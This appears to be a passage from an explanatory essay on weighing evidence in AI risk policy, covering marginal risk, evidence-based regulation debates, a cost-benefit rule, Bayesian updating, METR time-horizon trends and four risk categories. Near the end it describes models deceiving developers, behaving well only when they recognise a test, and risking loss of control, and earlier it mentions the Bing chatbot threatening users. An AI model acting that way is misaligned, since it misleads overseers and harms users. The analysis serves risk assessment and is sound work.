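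As an invented example, suppose the chance of a major attack was 1% a year before modern AI, and each of ten successive models raises it by a fifth. No single release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but after ten the chance is 6.2% a year. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They think it inappropriate to compare a new model with every model already available, because some of those lack adequate safeguards.

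Copying a rival's weaker safeguards can also raise the total risk directly. GovAI gives the example of bad health advice, which harms more people as more people use the model giving it. A second company with weak safeguards therefore adds to the harm, even if the first company's safeguards were just as weak.

One developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than the total risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone. Only the first such AI affects the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

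That developer could truthfully say that quitting would barely help. But a government able to stop all three could remove the whole 89.3%. Risk relative to competitors may be a reasonable measure for a company that controls only its own actions, but it is the wrong one for a regulator or for companies that could reach an agreement.

### Acting on modelled harm, or on a mixture

Some older industries set limits on modelled risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues note that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. They object that capability thresholds often neglect context, such as who is likely to attack, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

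Ziosi and colleagues are also wary of cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms cannot be quantified. They mention robust decision making, a method used in climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. Its usefulness for advanced AI is largely untested.

Righetti, like Vaccaro and colleagues, favors a portfolio of evidence, with occasional trials to check the benchmarks. This seems the most practical of the positions, but a developer would still have to decide what to do when the benchmark scores are alarming and the trial won't finish for months.

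### When demands for evidence serve delay

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the veto as one of several calls to base AI policy on evidence. Another came from the investor Martin Casado, who opposed departing from existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks.

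Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the 17 people behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent 2024 article, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose.

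The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse the argument, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. Commercial ties are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't refute it. The high standard of evidence proposed in the 2024 article applies only where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Someone could accept that standard and still support rules that commit a government to very little.

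Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They grant that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models. For a process rule, such as a duty to register large models or report incidents, they think limited understanding is a reason to act, because the rule produces the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly predicts that well-designed policy will speed up the research that later policy needs.

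The objections to such duties are that they would burden developers and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised many of these measures, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only by persuading policymakers. These are good answers when the duty is paperwork, but they don't help a developer decide whether to hold back a model, which can cost far more than filing a report.

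### A decision rule

For costly decisions, a simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. A developer or regulator should adopt a safeguard if:

probability × harm × share prevented > cost of the safeguard

The probability and the cost are both per year, and the cost includes any useful work that the safeguard blocks. For harms that happen many times a year, the expected number of events replaces the probability. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, so people who want extra protection against catastrophes would have to lower the threshold for safeguards against them.

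Suppose an assessor worries about an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that such attacks happen at a rate of one per 100 years and a 90% chance that the rate is one per 10,000 years, for an average of 0.109% a year. A developer elsewhere runs a shopping agent that makes 100 million purchases a year and sometimes pays a fake shop, losing $200. The developer thinks 10,000 and 200,000 such mistakes a year are equally likely. (All of these numbers are invented.)

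| | Rare catastrophe | Frequent small harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 0.00109 | 105,000 |
| Harm per event | $1 trillion | $200 |
| Share the safeguard prevents | 20% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per year | $218 million | $10.5 million |
| Cost of the safeguard per year | $50 million | $5 million |
| Break-even rate | 1 event per 4,000 years | 50,000 events per year |

Both safeguards pass. But either assessor could be wrong about the rate, and they have very different chances of finding out.

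### What a year of data can settle

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change an estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rate is high / chance of the evidence if the rate is low)

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is a good measure of how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Evidence that is about equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has a ratio near 1 and should hardly change anyone's view.

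The chance of four years without an attack is 96.1% at the high rate and 99.96% at the low one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.96. Four such years would lower the probability that the rate is high from 10% to 9.6%, and the estimated annual risk from 0.109% to 0.106%. The safeguard would still prevent an expected $211 million of harm a year, and it would take about 200 years without an attack to reverse the decision.

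The assessor could learn much more from a trial with people. If its result were four times as likely at the high rate as at the low one, the probability of the high rate would rise from 10% to 31%, and it would take about 140 years without an attack to cancel the effect. An actual attack during the four years would raise the probability from 10% to 91%, but by then the $1 trillion of damage would have happened.

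The shopping developer can check how many payments go to fake shops. At the end of a year, its staff audit 50,000 randomly chosen purchases and find 90 such payments. That implies 180,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 145,000 to 221,000. Even the low end is nearly three times the break-even rate. If they had found only six, the interval would run from about 4,400 to 26,100, and the developer should drop the safeguard. Without the safeguard, customers could lose up to $20 million more while the developer waits a year for the audit, but the company could refund them.

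The audit works because staff can recognize a fake shop and know which agent paid it. A year of general fraud data would be less conclusive.

### Lead time

Evidence also goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Over a given number of months:

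growth in time horizon = 2^(months / 3.6)

| Activity | Duration | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first warning about Astra's cyber ability to its release | 27 days | 1.2 times |
| Building the Zero Energy test network | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| A study that takes a year | 12 months | 10 times |
| A law that takes two years | 24 months | 100 times |

If the trend holds, the models described in a year-long study will have about a tenth of the time horizon of those available when the study is published. The first row suggests that a developer can strengthen safeguards in much less than a year, but OpenAI already had monitoring to build on, and a company without any would need longer.

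The order of work matters as much as its speed. Suppose a trial takes 12 months and safeguards take six. A developer that waits for the result before building will have protection after 18 months, when time horizons are 32 times as long as at the start. If it starts both at once, the safeguards will be ready when time horizons are 3.2 times as long, and it can use the trial's result to decide whether to keep them. At worst, the developer will have built safeguards it didn't need and run them for a few months.

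The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the time horizons themselves were much less certain.

It is less clear what a tenfold increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)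 reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

A tenfold longer horizon therefore doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger. The trend is probably most relevant to hacking, because an attacker can see at once whether an exploit works. It is much less informative about laboratory work or persuasion. The trend could also speed up. Cotra points out that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. At that pace, it would be hard to rely on Google DeepMind's expectation that it will foresee the risks it has deferred.

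### What should change the weights

The decision rule and the likelihood ratio together suggest giving harm records less weight when a harm is rare or severe. The quiet years show the problem with rarity, and severity adds to it by lowering the break-even rate. If the attack in the example did $10 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worthwhile at one attack per 40,000 years, and no record of quiet years could rule out a rate that low. Useful evidence about such harms has to come from capability tests, trials and near misses.

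A developer can rely more on evidence gathered after release if it can still withdraw the model. In a made-up example, criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and cuts the criminals off after three months, the damage is $30 million. If people have downloaded the model and the criminals keep using it for three years, the damage is $360 million. Kapoor and colleagues stress that nobody can recall released weights and that developers usually can't see how people use them. A developer planning to release weights should therefore require much stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

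*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for those well behind. It also acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm the model will do later. People can improve an open model for years, so the developer should test what it could do with further training and better tools.

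When harm can spread quickly, early evidence deserves more weight, even if it is less accurate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates urgency by how often harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. When urgency is high and the consequences are widespread and hard to reverse, it prioritizes assessing risks before deployment and preparing to intervene afterward.

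Errors in converting scores to harm matter more when choosing between risks than when deciding whether to act on one. In the example, the catastrophe safeguard prevents $4.40 of expected harm per dollar and the shopping safeguard $2.10. If the chance of the high attack rate were 4% instead of 10%, the catastrophe safeguard would prevent only about $2 per dollar. Both would still be worth buying, but a developer that could afford only one should choose the shopping safeguard. As with the two kilns, choosing between categories requires estimates of expected harm, even rough ones.

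### Four kinds of risk

These considerations lead to different weights for biological misuse, cyber misuse, persuasion and loss of control.

| Risk | Most weight before release | Main check afterward | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Capability tests, then trials with people | Attempted misuse and near misses | Blocked medical and biological research |
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on realistic test networks | Incidents and losses | Blocked work by defenders |
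| Persuasion | Experiments with people | Monitoring of campaigns and users | Less useful or legitimate speech |
| Loss of control | Tests of capability and safeguards | Near misses | Delay and the cost of monitoring |

For biological misuse, there have been too few attacks to learn much from, and one success could be catastrophic, so developers have good reason to act when their tests can't rule out serious help to an attacker. Developers should then use trials to correct the tests, since a model can score well and still barely help a novice in the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that information might not be the main barrier to an attack and that interventions at later steps might be stronger. Controls on laboratory materials, for example, protect against misuse of every model at once, and they may interfere less with ordinary research than a model that refuses to discuss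 viruses.

Cyber misuse needs two sets of weights. Ordinary fraud and ransomware are common enough that developers can use loss records to judge whether safeguards are worth their cost, despite the problems with attribution. An attack on a power grid is more like the rare catastrophe, so developers should rely on capability tests for it. Models' cyber skills are improving quickly, and tests such as Zero Energy resemble the real task better than most biological tests do, so a high score warrants prompt action.

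False alarms are especially harmful in cybersecurity because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. As an invented example, suppose a filter stops 90% of 1,000 malicious requests but also blocks 2% of a million legitimate ones. It stops 900 malicious requests and 20,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs $50, the filter is worthwhile only if each malicious request it stops would have done more than about $1,100 of damage on average. Malicious requests for working exploits are likely to exceed that amount, while routine questions about network security are unlikely to, which supports restricting only the requests for exploits.

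The case for a capability threshold is weakest for persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, but an experiment can't show how a campaign would fare among competing messages or whether its effects would last. Developers should give more weight to studies with people and to evidence collected after release. Broad restrictions would also block beneficial persuasion. The case for acting early is stronger where a campaign could decide an election, because a correction after the vote would come too late.

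Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that waiting until the risk of losing control of AI is clear might not leave enough time for the technical work needed to prevent it, at least if progress is very fast and models deceive their developers. They also called the probability of losing control particularly contested. Good behavior in a test deserves little weight if the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Near misses deserve a lot of weight, especially when independent investigators can examine them, because commercial incentives may bias the evidence that companies collect about their own systems.

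A false alarm about loss of control can do little harm or a great deal, depending on the response. Monitoring is a relatively small burden, and a developer can stop it if the danger turns out not to be real. A long pause would delay useful research and could let a less careful developer take the lead. Uncertain evidence can therefore justify monitoring and containment well before it justifies a long pause.
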